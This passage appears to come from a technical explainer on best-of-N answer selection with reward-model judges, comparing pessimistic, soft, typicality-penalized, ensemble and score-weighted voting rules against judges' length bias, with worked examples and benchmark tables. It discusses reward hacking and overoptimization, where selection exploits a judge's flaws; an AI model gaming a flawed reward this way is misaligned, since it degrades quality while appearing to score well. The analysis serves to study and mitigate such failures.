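In practice, the pessimistic rule's theoretical advantage has been hard to see. Sriraman and Block note that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, plain selection at the best value of N mostly beat it on either accuracy or compute. But finding that value requires quality labels. The pessimistic rule also has a setting to tune, β, though a poor choice of β does not make the answers worse and worse as N grows.

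### When length bias affects ordinary candidates

All the rules so far choose by score alone, so they treat a candidate that scored well for its length the same as one that scored well for its quality. This matters little if the judge errs only on extreme answers, which a cautious rule selects less often, but much more if the judge gives every candidate a moderate bonus for length.

In the earlier linear model, the score is quality + 0.5 × length + noise. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average is, on average, 0.67z better and 0.33z longer than a typical candidate. This holds at every z, so a rule that uses only scores can select higher or lower in the ranking but can't change the ratio of extra quality to extra length. The rows for the pessimistic, top-share and soft rules assume a very large pool.

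| Rule | Average score of selected answer | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, β = 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Pessimistic, cutoff at 1 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| Random pick from the top 1/16 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| Best of 64 | 2.34 | 1.56 | 0.78 |

The cautious rules return shorter answers than best-of-64 selection, but they lose twice as much quality as length, measured in standard deviations. For any set of candidates, plain selection is the best of these rules in this model because it always picks the highest-scoring candidate.

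The theoretical guarantees do not help here either. In this model, the judge misorders 27% of ordinary pairs. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss in win rate grows with the product of N and this share, and that product already exceeds 1 at N = 4. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, even though quality keeps rising with N.

Cautious rules do help when extra length is useful up to a point and then harmful. In the earlier example of this, the quality gain from plain selection peaked at 0.62 and then declined. With the best settings and a large pool, the pessimistic rule also gained 0.62, and a random pick from the top tenth gained 0.64. Soft selection gained only 0.50 because it picked low-scoring candidates too often.

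No rule that uses only the scores can gain more than 0.67 in this example. Removing the length term from the judge would raise the gain of plain best-of-64 selection from 0.57 to 1.66. Cautious selection limits the harm from a length bias but recovers little of the lost quality.

### Penalizing unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use more than the judge's score. Their method, called caution, lowers the scores of answers unlike those the generator typically writes. It relies on a small network that learns to predict a reward model's internal state on ordinary answers. On an unfamiliar kind of answer, the prediction tends to be worse. The method selects the candidate with the highest

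r(x, y) − λ·‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where T is the reward model's internal state, P is the network's prediction of it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training P requires prompts and sampled answers but no quality labels.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and OASST, a small reward model from 2023. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table shows the highest accuracy reached at any N up to 512 and the accuracy at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, most of which are not mathematical.

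| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined rule had the highest peak and lost only 1.5 points by N = 512, compared with almost 8 for the reward model. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical answers rather than from using the judge more carefully. A stronger judge might leave less room for improvement, although two small Skywork models from 2025 also lost accuracy at large N on GSM8K.

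Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the lightweight ones, but selection with them was less accurate at N = 512 (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82%). Yu and colleagues suggest that a predictor can no longer identify strange answers if it also works well on them.

In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, incorrect solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The solution also lacked the special marker that the instructions required before the final number. It may have dropped because of the missing marker, the wordiness or both, so the example is weak evidence that the method corrects length bias.

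Caution should do little to reduce a moderate length bias among ordinary candidates, because answers of 200 and 300 words can both be typical. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 × length to the score and the penalty subtracts 0.1 × length², with length measured in standard deviations from the average. The score then rises with length up to 2.5 standard deviations above average, which few candidates exceed. The penalty would also lower the scores of unusually short or unusually good answers.

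Regularized best-of-N selection, which Jinnai and colleagues introduced in 2024, similarly favors candidates close to the rest of the pool. It measures closeness by comparing numerical representations of the answers' text. Yu and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of N, which makes the method impractical even for moderately large pools.

Ichihara and colleagues (2025) studied this family of rules in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* and added a version that regularizes sentence length. Any rule that regularizes length this way selects the candidate with the highest r(x, y) + g(L(y)), where g depends only on length, so it is equivalent to correcting the judge's scores. It can offset a bias that affects every candidate, but it has the same weaknesses as the fixed length penalty.

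### Averaging several judges

A developer can also score each candidate with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) and *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) both found that ensembles reduce reward hacking. It can still occur when the models in the ensemble make the same mistakes.

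Judges in an ensemble often share a length bias. Suppose four judges follow the linear model, with the same length bonus and independent noise. Averaging their scores halves the standard deviation of the noise but doesn't change the bonus. In best-of-64 selection, the gain in quality rises from 1.56 to 1.91, and the gain in length rises from 0.78 to 0.96. Using the lowest score instead of the average would not remove the bonus either.

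If two of the judges instead penalized length as strongly as the other two rewarded it, the length bonus would cancel out. Quality would rise by 2.10, with no increase in length. Such a mix of judges is possible, since AllenAI-Llama-8B leans toward shorter AlpacaEval answers and Skywork-Llama-8B toward longer ones. Four versions of one reward model trained on the same data are much less likely to differ in this way.

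### Votes weighted by the judge's score

When candidates end in short answers that a program can match, the judge's scores can be combined with a vote. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compare two ways of doing this. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The other method, pessimistic verification, picks the answer a with the highest

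average score − α·log N/(n_a + 1),

where n_a is the number of solutions that reach it. The second term penalizes rare answers, and Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5.

Suppose ten solutions give three different answers to a problem whose correct answer is 15.

| Final answer (invented) | Solutions | Average score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.14 |
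| 15 | 3 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

A plain vote picks 12, best-of-10 selection picks 40, and both combined methods pick 15.

Montgomery and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter generator and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. AIME is a mathematics competition for high school students, and LiveBench Math is a mathematics benchmark. The table shows accuracy with 32 candidates.

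| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Plain vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The verifier did worse than a plain vote on three of the four sets when it chose alone, but it improved the vote on all four. The gains are small. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem. Scoring 32 solutions took about 2% of the computation needed to write them, whereas a generative verifier that checked each solution once used more computation than writing the solutions did.

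Weighted voting can reduce the effect of a length bias even when the bias affects ordinary candidates. A single long, wrong solution can win best-of-N selection, but in a weighted vote its length bonus raises only one of the votes for its answer. The bonuses largely average out within each group if solution lengths vary in the same way for every answer, but not if most solutions that reach a particular wrong answer are long, for example because they all take the same roundabout approach.

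Unlike plain selection, weighted voting also depends on the zero point of the scores. Adding a positive constant to every score gives more weight to common answers, and each response with a negative score lowers its answer's total. Weighted voting therefore suits a verifier that outputs probabilities better than a reward model with an arbitrary scale.

The vote settles only the final answer. If the system then shows the user the highest-scored solution in the winning group, a judge that favors length will still tend to choose a long one.
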